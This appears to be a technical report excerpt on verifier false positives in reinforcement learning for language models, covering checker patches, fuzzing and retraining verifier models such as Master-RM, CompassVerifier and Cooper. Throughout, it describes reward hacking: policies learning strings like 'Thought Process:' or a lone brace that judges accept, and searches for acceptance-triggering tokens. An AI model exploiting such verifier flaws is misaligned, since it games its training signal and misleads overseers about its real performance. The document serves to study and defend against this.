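Human labelling is a last resort, but it may be the only way to catch errors caused by a wrong reference answer. Every automatic labeller discussed so far, except those that work without references, compares the rollout with the same reference answer as the verifier. If that reference is wrong, they can all agree on the wrong label. Gupta and Joshi mention a study that collected model answers marked as wrong and found that 16.4% were correct, because the reference was incomplete or the comparison had failed. Someone who works through the problem can notice such errors.

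In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) used a large annotation effort on mathematics to produce the Outcome-based Process Verifier (OPV). Its task is harder than comparing final answers because it must identify the first step that contains an error in a solution that another model has condensed to its essential steps. A solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning counts as wrong. *OPV* put the share of such solutions at 7.0% in a widely used training dataset whose solutions had passed an answer check. They are not false positives as this report uses the term, because their final answers are correct.

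Wu and colleagues chose what to annotate by the verifier's own uncertainty. In each round the current OPV judged every solution in the pool $N$ times, and the researchers computed how often it gave its most common verdict:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\max_{\ell}\,\#\{\text{judgments naming step } \ell\}$$

where a special value of $\ell$ stands for "no error". Solutions with low consistency went to experts, who marked the first wrong step and explained the mistake. The team then retrained OPV on all the annotations so far, through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and used the new version to choose the next batch. The finished dataset has more than 40,000 expert annotations, including 2,200 held out as a test.

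Most of OPV's improvement over its 32-billion-parameter starting model came in later versions. On the held-out test, without reference answers, the starting model correctly judged whether a solution contained an error 69.4% of the time. An early version of OPV scored 69.8%, a later one 77.6% and the final one 83.1%. With reference answers, the early version scored 76.1%, below the starting model's 78.7%, while the final version reached 87.2%. Someone who checked the results after paying for the first rounds of annotation could reasonably have concluded that the approach did not work.

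Most audits for the retraining loop would need far fewer labels. The labels would also be easier to produce, because a person can usually decide whether a final answer matches a reference much faster than they can find a flaw in a proof. Experts can still make mistakes, and Wu and colleagues excluded cases from reinforcement learning that even their annotators found ambiguous.

Wu and colleagues' method of selecting cases for expert labelling by uncertainty would transfer badly to reinforcement learning. The solutions in OPV's pool came from models that were not training against OPV, so there was no particular reason to expect its mistakes to be confident ones. Training against a verifier pushes a policy towards answers that the verifier accepts reliably. If a verifier accepts a lone brace on all $N$ passes, the brace gets the highest possible consistency score, and selection by uncertainty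 never picks it for expert review. Wu and colleagues guarded against overconfidence by adding a small proportion of high-consistency cases to each batch. When a policy is actively exploiting the verifier, those cases would probably have to make up most of the audit.

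## Patching a rule-based checker during training

When an audit finds a wrong answer that a rule-based checker accepted, an engineer can usually find the line of code responsible and change it. This takes far less work than retraining a verifier model and needs no training data. But most rules exist to accept certain correct answers, and a stricter rule may reject some of those.

### One false positive from start to finish

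In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited four rule-based checkers and traced the off-by-one error mentioned earlier to a single constant in one of them. The faulty checker is a cascade that compares the answer with the reference as strings, then as numbers, and finally as symbolic expressions. Xin gave it 1,287 answers that each missed the reference by one. It rejected every answer whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected all 1,287 answers.

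Suppose this error surfaces during training, in a long solution that ends with 10,001 in a LaTeX box when the reference is 10,000. The engineer first removes the reasoning, the box and the comma. If the checker still accepts the answer, neither extraction (finding the final answer in the text) nor normalisation (tidying its notation) caused the false positive. Next the engineer varies the numbers. The checker rejects 9,001 for 9,000 and 10,002 for 10,000, so whether it accepts an answer depends on the size of the error relative to the reference.

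False positives can also arise during parsing and normalisation. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a checker that lost the exponent while parsing a boxed $a^2$, so it could accept $a^2$ when the reference was $a$. Some open-source checkers delete units during normalisation, which makes 5 m and 5 cm identical.

In Xin's example the fault lies in the numeric comparison, which accepts an answer $a$ for a reference $r$ whenever

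$$|a - r| \le 10^{-4}\,|r|$$

The permitted error is 1 when the reference answer is 10,000 and 100 when it is a million. Any correct answer rounded to five significant figures passes.

Requiring exact equality would fix this, but it would also reject correct answers. For example, $10,000 invested at 5% a year grows to $12,762.82 after five years. If the dataset's author rounded the reference to 12,763, exact equality rejects the more precise answer. A fixed tolerance of 0.5 accepts it, but also accepts 2.4 when the reference is 2. A better patch uses whichever limit is smaller:

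$$|a - r| \le \min\left(10^{-4}\,|r|,\ 0.5\right)$$

| Reference | Answer | Correct? | Original rule | Exact equality | Within 0.5 | Smaller limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,001 | No | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| 12,763 | 12,762.82 | Yes | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2 | 2.4 | No | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| 4,188,790 | 4,188,800 | Depends on the question | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

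The last row gives the volume of a sphere of radius 100. A policy that takes π as 3.1416 gets 4,188,800, which is a reasonable answer if the problem asks for an approximation. The patch rejects it, so even the best of these rules creates some false negatives.

Switching to one of the checkers without the fault would have greater drawbacks. One of them, a string normaliser, rejected 25.4% of equivalent rewrites between fractions and decimals in Xin's audit. The cascade accepted every equivalent rewrite for which it returned a verdict.

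The engineer should also look for other uses of the same tolerance constant. In some open-source checkers, the symbolic step ends by evaluating both expressions and comparing them with the same tolerance. If the engineer patches only the numeric step, such a checker can reject 10,001 and still accept $10^4 + 1$.

### Replaying stored rollouts

Before the new checker supplies any rewards, the engineer runs it on stored rollouts and compares its verdicts with the old ones. The stored set has to include both accepted and rejected rollouts. A verdict that flips from accepted to rejected is either a repaired false positive or a new false negative. The reverse flip is either a repaired false negative or a new false positive. The engineer only has to label the flips, which is much less work than another audit of everything the checker accepts.

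The patched rule's limit is never larger than the original, so no verdict should change from rejected to accepted. If one does, the edit had an unintended effect.

It also helps to count the affected groups. If the flipped rollout was the only one accepted in a group of eight, the patch removes an advantage of +2.65 and leaves the prompt with no training signal. If seven of the eight were accepted, flipping one changes its advantage from +0.38 to −1.73, so training discourages the answer instead of reinforcing it.

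The replay should record crashes and timeouts separately from rejections. Xin's cascade returned no verdict on 12.7% of equivalent rewrites, including every unreduced fraction and every answer in set notation. If the training code gives such answers a reward of 0, a crash has the same effect on the policy as a rejection. The engineer still needs to distinguish the two, because a patch that makes the checker crash on large numbers could otherwise appear to have fixed the off-by-one error.

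The swap should happen between batches. GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so the same version of the checker has to grade the whole group. The training reward may then drop simply because the new checker no longer rewards wrong answers. Re-scoring old rollouts with the new checker makes the rewards before and after the swap comparable. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes the same precaution in evaluation. The company used its new checker to re-evaluate all 3,751 models ever submitted to its leaderboard.

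### Regression tests

The engineer adds each reduced false positive to the replay set as a regression test, a stored case with a known verdict that every new version must reproduce. A rule that handles only 10,001 would pass a test on that case alone, so the test set should also include neighbouring cases, such as errors of 1, 10 and 100 on reference answers from 100 to 100 million.

The set also needs correct answers, and a program can generate many of these without a labeller. Xin rewrites a reference answer without changing its meaning, for instance by adding a space or turning a fraction into a decimal, so a checker that rejects the result is wrong. Other rewrites change the meaning to produce answers known to be wrong. With 43 rewrites and 4,990 references, Xin collected 307,420 verdicts using only CPUs.

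Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the wrong rejections by Math-Verify's default configuration among the formats it is supposed to handle. For example, it accepts one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejects the same fraction followed by a full stop. These errors withhold reward from correct answers, but a loop that tests only for false positives would never find them.

Generated variants don't cover everything a policy writes, so the tests also need correct answers from real rollouts. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) gives an example from agent tasks, where one language model looks for exploits and another patches the verifier. The procedure keeps a patch only if a third model can still pass by solving the task legitimately. When the researchers replaced that model with a simpler check on a reference solution, the check accepted a patch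 that blocked a legitimate programming function along with the exploits, because the reference solution never used that function.

The same precaution applies when a language model writes the patch. Gupta and Joshi report that 61.9% of the repair tests language models wrote for one set of code tasks were defective and rejected the reference solution.

### Fuzzing the checker

Regression tests cover only errors that someone has already found. Fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs to find failures, can find some of the others before a policy does. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tried this on verifiers for arithmetic, software tool calls and short programs. For arithmetic, the fuzzer generated contradictory answers, partial answers, unmarked answers, loosely rounded numbers and equivalent fractions. Ray ran each case through both a deliberately buggy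 checker and a stricter version of it to find cases that only the buggy one accepted.

Each of ten arithmetic runs used 120 wrong answers and 80 correct ones. The buggy checker accepted 83% of the wrong answers and the strict one accepted none. Ray also added the repairs one at a time. A checker that took the first number in the response as the answer accepted 100 of the 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28. A check for contradictory answers, added next, caught none of the remaining 28, though it might have seemed useful if it had been added first. A tighter numeric tolerance then brought the number to zero.

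Ray then replayed 100 arithmetic cases on existing software. Math-Verify accepted 10 of the 60 wrong answers, all in responses that mentioned the right number in prose without marking it as the final answer. Whether these are errors depends on how strictly the task defines an answer. A checker built on SymPy, the algebra library that Xin's cascade also uses, accepted none of the 60. Ray presents this as a trade-off because the SymPy checker accepted fewer cases overall and could parse only 76 of the 100, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. However, both checkers accepted all 40 correct answers, so the SymPy checker did not reject any correct answers in this test.

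Simple search quickly exploited the planted bugs. Ray sampled from a fixed pool of response templates and found an exploit in the buggy arithmetic checker within four queries in each of 100 trials. A small policy-gradient learner that chose among templates reached an average reward of 0.97, but the strict checker accepted only 17% of its answers.

These results show that fuzzing finds the kinds of bug its author anticipated. Ray planted the bugs, wrote the templates and built the strict checker used as the standard of correctness, and no language model was trained. In the retraining loop, false positives from the audit can supply the starting templates, which would make the fuzzer's test cases more like what the policy writes.

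### Which false positives deserve a patch

Every patch risks new false negatives, so some false positives are better left alone. Gupta and Joshi's account of the experiments by Egashira's group suggests a way to rank false positives. The damage from a planted trigger depended on the extra reward it earned multiplied by how often the policy produced it at the start of training. Rewarding any response that contained the word "python" cut accuracy on arithmetic tasks to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. A trigger that worked only half the time was not exploited.

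By that standard, the off-by-one error is a low priority, since a policy is unlikely to learn to trigger it. The patch is probably worthwhile if it rejects few correct answers in the replay. If it removes five false positives but also rejects forty correctly rounded answers, the engineer should leave the rule as it is.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), a preregistered study, provides some direct evidence about what happens when nobody patches the checker. Zhang trained small models to write Python programs, with test suites as the verifier. One arm used the original tests from the MBPP benchmark, about three per task, which accept some wrong programs. The other used about a hundred additional tests per task. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training tasks, the random seeds and the 400 steps of GRPO. Zhang scored both arms on held-out tasks with the larger suites.

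In the main experiment, which used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with five seeds per arm, training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests than with the larger suites. On held-out tasks, the arm with the larger suites scored only 0.20 points higher at the end of training, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. The share of accepted programs that failed the additional tests rose slightly, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

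Zhang also trained two other model families for 800 steps, with three seeds per arm, to see whether the exploits would spread in a longer run. Zhang tracked the share of groups in which every accepted program was a false positive, so that GRPO reinforced only wrong programs. That share didn't clearly rise in any of the 12 runs. The result is solid for the DeepSeek model but weaker for the Llama model, where the test would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time.

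The false positives were also concentrated in a few tasks. Zhang estimates that repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would remove about half of the false positives. This estimate seems to come from the false-positive counts rather than a new training run, so the effect of the repairs on the policy is unknown. Replacing all the suites gained only 0.20 points, so repairing 18 would probably not have improved the model much, although it would have made the training reward more accurate.

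Zhang could predict most of the tasks that would produce many false positives by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and running both test suites on them. The correlation between a task's score on this check and its share of false positives during training was 0.80. An engineer could run the same check on a mathematics dataset using two answer checkers.

Disagreements between two checkers still need auditing. Zhang examined all 2,821 supposed false positives from the main experiment and could confirm only 47.6% as wrong programs. Many of the others came from faults in the additional tests, such as rejecting correct code or using invalid inputs. Patching every disagreement would have copied those faults into the verifier.

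These findings only partly apply to mathematics. Each weak test suite in Zhang's study accepts particular wrong programs for one task, and a program that exploits it earns no reward on other tasks. On the task feature with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so there was no common text to reinforce. A mathematics checker uses the same extraction and comparison rules for every problem, so if it accepts an empty box, the policy can earn reward with an empty box on any problem.

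The logic task on which reward and correctness diverged from about step 250 looks more like that case. Its checker tested only the predicted labels, and Gupta and Joshi report that policies learned to list labels instead of working out the rule behind them. Zhang's models were also small, and a stronger policy might find exploits that they missed. Zhang's study therefore supports ignoring errors confined to single problems, or correcting those problems' reference answers, but it gives little reason to think that a faulty rule applied to the whole dataset is harmless.

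### What rules cannot express

Some errors have no good patch because the correct verdict depends on information the rules don't use. In the sphere example, 4,188,800 is right if the question asks for an approximation and wrong if it asks for the nearest whole number. A checker that compares only the answer and the reference cannot distinguish these cases, so any tolerance will give the wrong verdict for one of them.

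Huang and colleagues note that rule-based checkers do poorly when an answer gives the same quantity in a different unit. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that words mixed into the answer were the main reason such checkers rejected correct responses. An engineer can add a rule for each new phrase or conversion, but each new rule could also make the checker accept a wrong answer.

A verifier model can read the question and handle these cases, but in a hybrid like the one Huang's group built, it may also accept the 10,001 that the patched rule rejects. Correcting that error requires retraining the model, because it has no tolerance constant to edit.

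## Retraining a verifier model between phases of policy training

If a verifier model accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000, an engineer can correct it only by changing its prompt or its weights, because there is no faulty line of code to fix. Changing the weights requires choosing training examples. In the simplest arrangement, the engineer pauses policy training, builds a dataset from the audited rollouts, retrains the verifier on it and tests the result.

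### From audited rollouts to a training loss

Each training example consists of a question $q$, a reference answer $a^*$, a response $o$ and a label $y$, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A false positive from the audit becomes an example with label 0. The stored response should be exactly the text the verifier received, because some training code sends the verifier only the last lines of a rollout.

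A classifier computes a score $z$ from this input, which gives a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ that the answer is correct. It usually accepts when $p$ exceeds 0.5. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\bigr]$$

Apart from the factor $1/N$, the derivative of this loss with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i - y_i$. If the verifier accepts a lone brace with $p = 0.99$, the corrected label pulls its score down with a strength of 0.99, while a correct answer already accepted with $p = 0.95$ pulls the score up with a strength of only 0.05. Even a few confident false positives therefore have a large effect at first. A labelling mistake can have an equally large effect. If the audit wrongly marks a correct answer in unusual notation as a false positive, and the verifier had accepted it with $p = 0.99$, that label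 also pulls the score down with a strength of 0.99. Labels of the quality that Math-Verify gave earlier would therefore make the retrained verifier substantially worse.

A generative judge is a language model that writes its verdict as text, and it trains on the usual next-token loss. If the verdict is a single token, YES or NO, the loss on a correct response splits into two parts:

$$-\log P(\text{YES}) = -\log\frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES})+P(\text{NO})} - \log\bigl[P(\text{YES})+P(\text{NO})\bigr]$$

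The first part is the binary cross-entropy again, with $z$ equal to the difference between the model's raw scores for the two words. The second part penalises any probability on other words and is close to zero once the model has learned the format, so a judge that answers in one word trains almost exactly like a classifier.

A judge that reasons before its verdict is harder to retrain. In a 400-token transcript, the verdict accounts for only one of the 400 terms in the loss. The audit provides only the verdict, so the reasoning has to come from elsewhere. Huang's group used the judge's own transcripts, keeping those that reached the right verdict. But if a judge accepts a lone brace as an answer on every attempt, none of its transcripts reach the right verdict, and this filter would remove all examples of the exploit from the training data. A stronger model would have to write the reasoning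 for those examples.

### Balance, contrast and replay

Suppose the engineer fine-tunes the verifier on 500 false positives and nothing else. Every label is 0, so the verifier can minimise the loss by rejecting everything. A milder imbalance shifts its decisions in the same direction. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a well-fitted classifier contain the share $\pi$ of correct answers in its training data:

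$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{P(o \mid \text{correct})}{P(o \mid \text{wrong})} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Both probabilities on the right also depend on the question and the reference. Lowering $\pi$ from 50% to 10% subtracts 2.2 from the log-odds. An answer that would have received $p = 0.8$ then gets 0.31, so the verifier rejects it. The engineer can offset this by adding correct examples, giving them more weight in the loss or lowering the acceptance threshold.

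In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this imbalance when they collected difficult cases for a benchmark. Human annotators marked as incorrect most of the responses that automatic judges had disagreed about, and the team removed similar incorrect responses to restore the balance.

A verifier retrained on a balanced dataset can still learn the wrong rule. If all the wrong answers are lone braces and all the correct ones are ordinary numbers, a verifier that rejects every answer containing a brace fits the data perfectly, but it would also reject a correctly written set such as {1, 2}. Similarly, if every training example that opens with "Thought process:" has label 0, the verifier may learn to reject the phrase itself, and correct solutions that open with it will receive no reward.

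Contrast examples prevent this by changing one thing at a time. For a question whose reference answer is {1, 2}, they might look like this:

| Response | Label | Shortcut that the example rules out |
|---|---|---|
| `{` | 0 | Accepting a brace by itself |
| `{1, 2}` | 1 | Rejecting every answer with a brace |
| `{2, 1}` | 1 | Requiring the same string as the reference |
| `{1, 3}` | 0 | Accepting any complete set |

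A program can produce many such examples without a labeller by taking a false positive, keeping the surrounding text and inserting the reference answer as the final answer. The new response is correct by construction. Doing this for every false positive makes the suspicious phrase appear equally often in right and wrong responses, so it no longer helps to predict the label.

The replay set is necessary because once the verifier rejects braces, the policy stops writing them and later audits find none. If the data for round three contains only gibberish, the loss doesn't depend on how the verifier treats braces, and the new weight updates can undo the earlier repair. Replay prevents this as long as the verifier can fit the old and new examples together. No published experiment appears to have measured how much replay helps an answer verifier, so the right proportion of replayed examples is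 a guess.

After a collapse, an audit may return thousands of copies of one string. A random split puts that string in both the training and test data, so the test shows only that the verifier has memorised it. It is better to cap the number of copies and reserve some exploits, or some phrasings of each, for testing only.

### Master-RM

The clearest published example of such a repair began with the failed run mentioned earlier, in which the policy collapsed into writing "Thought Process:". In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 general questions, using REINFORCE with four rollouts per question. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared each response with the reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply.

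The team then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. It answered 94.26% of them with that phrase alone, another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step," and nearly all of the rest with similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

To build a more robust verifier, Zhao and colleagues started from a public dataset of 160,000 responses labelled by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the same model that the policy had exploited. Its labels were good enough for ordinary responses, but the team needed a different source of labels for openers. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini solve each one step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. A typical example is a statement that the solver must find the mode, median and average of some donations. The team labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong, and these labels needed no audit because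 such sentences end before reaching an answer.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one epoch on the combined 180,000 examples, using the next-token loss on a YES or NO verdict, and called the result Master-RM. The natural comparison is with Multi-sub RM, which another group had trained from the same model on the original 160,000 examples. The Master-RM researchers tested the verifiers with ten empty responses, such as a colon or "Solution", none of which were among the added examples.

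| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Multi-sub RM | Master-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty responses accepted, average over five datasets | 12.6% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Highest rate for any response and dataset | 31.0% | 11.5% | 2.9% |
| Average on MATH | 22.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Average on NaturalReasoning (general questions) | 15.2% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Agreement with human labels (Cohen's kappa) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
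| Accuracy on VerifyBench | 89.1% | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard | 80.2% | 82.5% | 84.4% |

The truncated responses clearly helped on general questions. But on the three mathematics datasets, Multi-sub RM already accepted each empty response at most 0.3% of the time, so there was almost no room for improvement. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came with ordinary verifier training, although the untrained model also used a different prompt. A 32-billion-parameter Master-RM accepted 0.8% of empty responses on average, more than the 7-billion-parameter one.

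The lower rows of the table test whether the extra negatives made the verifier too strict. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. In the first version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues reported plain agreement with GPT-4o, on which the small Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 0.56. Its kappa in the current version is 0.10, which better reflects how close it is to guessing. Master-RM and Multi-sub RM both score 0.91 on this comparison, and on the other tests they differ only slightly, with neither consistently ahead. Master-RM doesn't seem to have become stricter in general, though none of these tests has a separate score for correct answers that begin with an opener.

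Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM once, offline, with synthetic negatives added to its data. They did not collect new false positives and retrain it, and they report no policy trained against it. The first version of the paper describes the augmentation as "an initial step". Their results show that a verifier can learn to reject a family of empty responses from examples that are similar but not identical, but they do not show which other false positives a policy would find if trained against that verifier.

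For mathematics, removing the question from the verifier's prompt may be worth trying before any retraining. When Zhao and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct only the response and the reference, its average acceptance of empty responses fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 87.6% to zero on the easier GSM8K. The 7-billion-parameter model still accepted "Solution" for 22.2% of the MATH problems. Without the question, a verifier model also loses its advantage over a rule-based checker in cases like the sphere.

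### Training on a catalogue of errors

CompassVerifier covers a much wider range of mistakes. Liu and colleagues gathered more than 1.3 million responses from 53 models and had three Qwen2.5 models judge them. When all three agreed, the team discarded the response as too easy. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest using several different prompts. When its verdicts on a response agreed, the response went into the training pool. Many of the others went to human annotators.

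Like the uncertainty-based selection used for OPV, this filter could miss the most reliable exploits, because an empty response that all three Qwen models wrongly accept gets a unanimous verdict. On three mathematics datasets, Math-Verify also voted, and it would normally reject such a response, so the verdict would not be unanimous.

Experts then checked 5,000 labelled responses and recorded why the judges had erred. The team clustered these explanations into more than 20 kinds of error and turned these into templates for generating new training examples. The errors include rejecting a correct length because its units differ from the reference, and accepting an interval that includes the wrong endpoint. An equivalent but unsimplified formula counts as wrong if the question asked for simplification, so even variants known to be correct have to follow the wording of the question.

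In a separate procedure, DeepSeek-V3 wrote one to three formula variants of each reference answer in different notation, a computer algebra system checked that they were equal, and experts reviewed a sample. Without the formula variants or the error templates, the 7-billion-parameter verifier reached 84.0% accuracy on the team's benchmark, VerifierBench, which covers mathematics and three other areas. Adding the variants raised accuracy to 86.7%, adding the templates raised it to 86.4%, and adding both raised it to 87.5%.

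CompassVerifier-7B also scored 88.1% on the hard part of VerifyBench, compared with 84.4% for Master-RM in experiments by Zhao's group. Multi-sub RM scored almost the same on this part in both papers (82.4% and 82.5%), so the comparison is probably fair. Liu and colleagues do not report how often CompassVerifier accepts the ten empty responses.

Each policy training run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, used GRPO, and took its reward from a different verifier. The base model scored 34.1% on MATH-500 and 2.7% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems.

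| Verifier supplying the reward | Verifier's accuracy on VerifierBench mathematics | Policy on MATH-500 | Policy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | Not reported | 63.1% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 53.1% | 81.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.1% | 81.2% | 19.8% |
| Multi-sub RM | 71.2% | 80.5% | 17.4% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 79.4% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 84.1% | 83.3% | 21.2% |

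The two CompassVerifiers gave the best results, but verification accuracy otherwise predicted policy performance poorly. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judged barely half of the benchmark's mathematics cases correctly, yet its policy beat the one trained against Multi-sub RM and came within a point of CompassVerifier-7B's on MATH-500. One likely reason is that the benchmark leaves out easy cases, which probably make up most training rollouts. Liu and colleagues report the policies' final scores but don't compare training reward with true reward during training, so they could have missed a small share of rollouts that exploited the verifier.

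### Direct verdicts or written reasoning

Master-RM, CompassVerifier and xVerify are language models, but they output a verdict immediately and so train much like classifiers. They are convenient to retrain because an audit label is the complete training target. They also run faster than judges that reason first, and an engineer can make them stricter between rounds by raising the acceptance threshold.

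Having a judge reason before its verdict does not reliably reduce false positives, either. Zhao and colleagues had several models do this five times per response and took the majority verdict. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average acceptance rate for the empty responses rose from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 22.1% to 51.6% on MATH. For Llama-3-8B, the rate on MATH fell from 85.6% to 42.5%, so the effect depends on the model.

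Policies can also exploit direct scores. Gupta and Joshi describe this happening with process reward models, which assign numerical scores to reasoning steps. In one case, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. In another, rephrasing the policy's responses removed 43% of its gain in reward, so that part had depended on wording. These models usually score a solution without seeing a reference answer, and a classifier that sees one may be harder to exploit. A direct verdict still seems a better default for the loop than written reasoning, mainly because it is easier to correct. The main advantage of written reasoning is that an engineer can sometimes read why the judge accepted a wrong answer.

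### Tests before the new verifier takes over

The test that takes the least compute is to run the new verifier on the held-out part of the replay set. If it rejects all 300 independent examples of an exploit, its false-positive rate on that exploit is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Even 1% may be too high on problems that the policy cannot solve. At that rate, if all eight rollouts in a group use the exploit, the verifier has a 7.7% chance of accepting at least one, assuming independent errors. GRPO strongly reinforces a rollout when it is the only one accepted in its group.

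The test should also include rewordings that the verifier hasn't seen. Zhao and colleagues found some by searching 1.5 million short texts for ones close in meaning to known exploits. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." as a correct answer to 50.0% of GSM8K questions. Gupta and Joshi describe a stronger attack that searches the judge's own output distribution for tokens that trigger acceptance. It raised false-positive rates above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, though they call this an upper bound because more realistic tokens were less effective.

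Testing the new verifier on variants known to be correct shows whether it has become too strict. Running the old and new verifiers on the same answers makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose that on 1,000 variants the new verifier rejects 30 that the old one accepted, and accepts 10 that the old one rejected. If the two were equally good, the difference between these counts would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$, so a difference of 20 is unlikely to be chance. Results should also be broken down by type of answer, because an overall average would hide a further drop on a type the verifier already handles poorly. CompassVerifier-7B, for example, is right on 95.6% of the multiple-choice cases in its benchmark but only 71.1% of the formulas.

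Both of these sets become outdated as the policy changes, so the engineer should also sample fresh rollouts from the current policy and run both verifiers on them. The audit covers every answer whose verdict changed, plus a random sample of the answers that both verifiers accept, in case the same exploit works on both.

None of these tests measures what happens when a policy optimises against the new verifier. Zhang makes the same point about code, where auditing a test suite does not measure the effect of training on it. The last test is therefore a short trial run of reinforcement learning in which something more trustworthy than the new verifier measures the true reward.

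*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) provides a template for this from a different field, where policies explain the decisions of access rules written as code. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each of several deliberately degraded verifiers while an exact verifier scored every rollout, which showed the gap between the two rewards at each step. Mathematics rarely has an exact verifier that is practical to run on every rollout, so regular audits have to take its place. A stronger model can help with these audits, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which studies rewards based on grading rubrics, cautions that agreement with a stronger verifier does not establish correctness.

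A trial can easily end before the policy learns to exploit the verifier. In the failures described so far, this took roughly 120, 200, 400 and 450 steps, so all four verifiers would have passed a 100-step trial. A trial can also miss a problem by chance. In the study where five of ten runs on a mathematics dataset collapsed, a single trial would have had an even chance of showing no collapse. Three trials would all have shown no collapse about 12% of the time, and five about 3%.

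Five trials of 500 steps could use more compute than the main run. An option that uses less is to save a checkpoint, resume the main run with the new verifier, and audit the verifier closely for the first few hundred steps. If it fails, the rollouts from those steps contain the false positives needed to train the next version.

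## Updating the verifier model at every training step

Between two rounds of retraining, the policy may train for hundreds of steps against an unchanged verifier, which is long enough for an exploit to take over. Hong and colleagues shorten this period to a single step in Cooper, a method that updates the policy and then the verifier model at every training step. Cooper is probably the closest published experiment to the retraining loop on mathematics problems, but it doesn't train the verifier on the policy's false positives.

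### Cooper's two stages

Cooper starts with VerifyRM, the same 1.5-billion-parameter classifier that the policy exploited near step 120 when the classifier's weights were frozen. The reward is the sigmoid of VerifyRM's raw score $R(q,a,o)$, where $q$ is the question, $a$ is the reference answer and $o$ is the response.

The first stage is ordinary GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem, except that the rewards stay fractional. Suppose the policy cannot solve a problem, so all 16 rollouts are wrong, and VerifyRM gives one of them 0.02 and the others 0.01. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the rollout with 0.02 gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as if it were the only one accepted by a verifier that only accepts or rejects. If that verifier rejected all 16, they would all get a reward of 0 and the problem would contribute nothing to the update. With fractional rewards, a policy can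 therefore start moving towards an exploit well before the verifier would accept it.

The second stage builds one pair of responses for each problem. Cooper picks a random rollout that Math-Verify accepts as the positive example, $o^+$. An assistant model then rewrites it into a wrong response, $o^-$. The prompt asks for faulty reasoning throughout, an incorrect result, a similar length and a plausible appearance. If Math-Verify accepts the rewrite, the assistant tries again. Cooper skips the problem if it can't form a valid pair. The verifier then trains on the pairwise loss:

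$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(R(q,a,o^+) - R(q,a,o^-)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The loss falls as the correct response's score rises above the rewrite's. The gradient pushes the two scores apart with a strength of $\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the correct response's score minus the rewrite's. This strength is 0.5 when the scores are equal and close to zero when the correct response scores far higher. The loss depends only on $\Delta$, so adding 5 to every score would leave it unchanged, even though many more wrong answers would then have rewards above 0.5. The cross-entropy loss from VerifyRM's original training prevents this kind of drift.

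The labels are probably fairly clean, because Math-Verify's rejections, which are less reliable than its acceptances, are used only to check answers that the assistant meant to get wrong. If the assistant accidentally left 10% of those answers correct, and Math-Verify performed as it did on VerifyBench, about 4% of the answers labeled wrong would be correct.

### Why the missing false positives matter

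Neither response in a pair is a false positive from the policy. The positive response is almost always correct, and the policy didn't write the negative one, which the verifier may never have accepted.

Suppose the policy outputs a lone brace and VerifyRM gives it a raw score of 6. On the same problem, a correct solution scores 4 and the assistant's rewrite scores −4. The brace earns a reward of 0.998 and the correct solution 0.982, so reinforcement learning favours the brace. The verifier is trained on the pair made up of the correct solution and the rewrite, which it already ranks correctly, so the loss gradient with respect to their score difference has a magnitude of only 0.0003. If the brace were in the training data with label 0, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to its score would be 0.998, which would lower that score.

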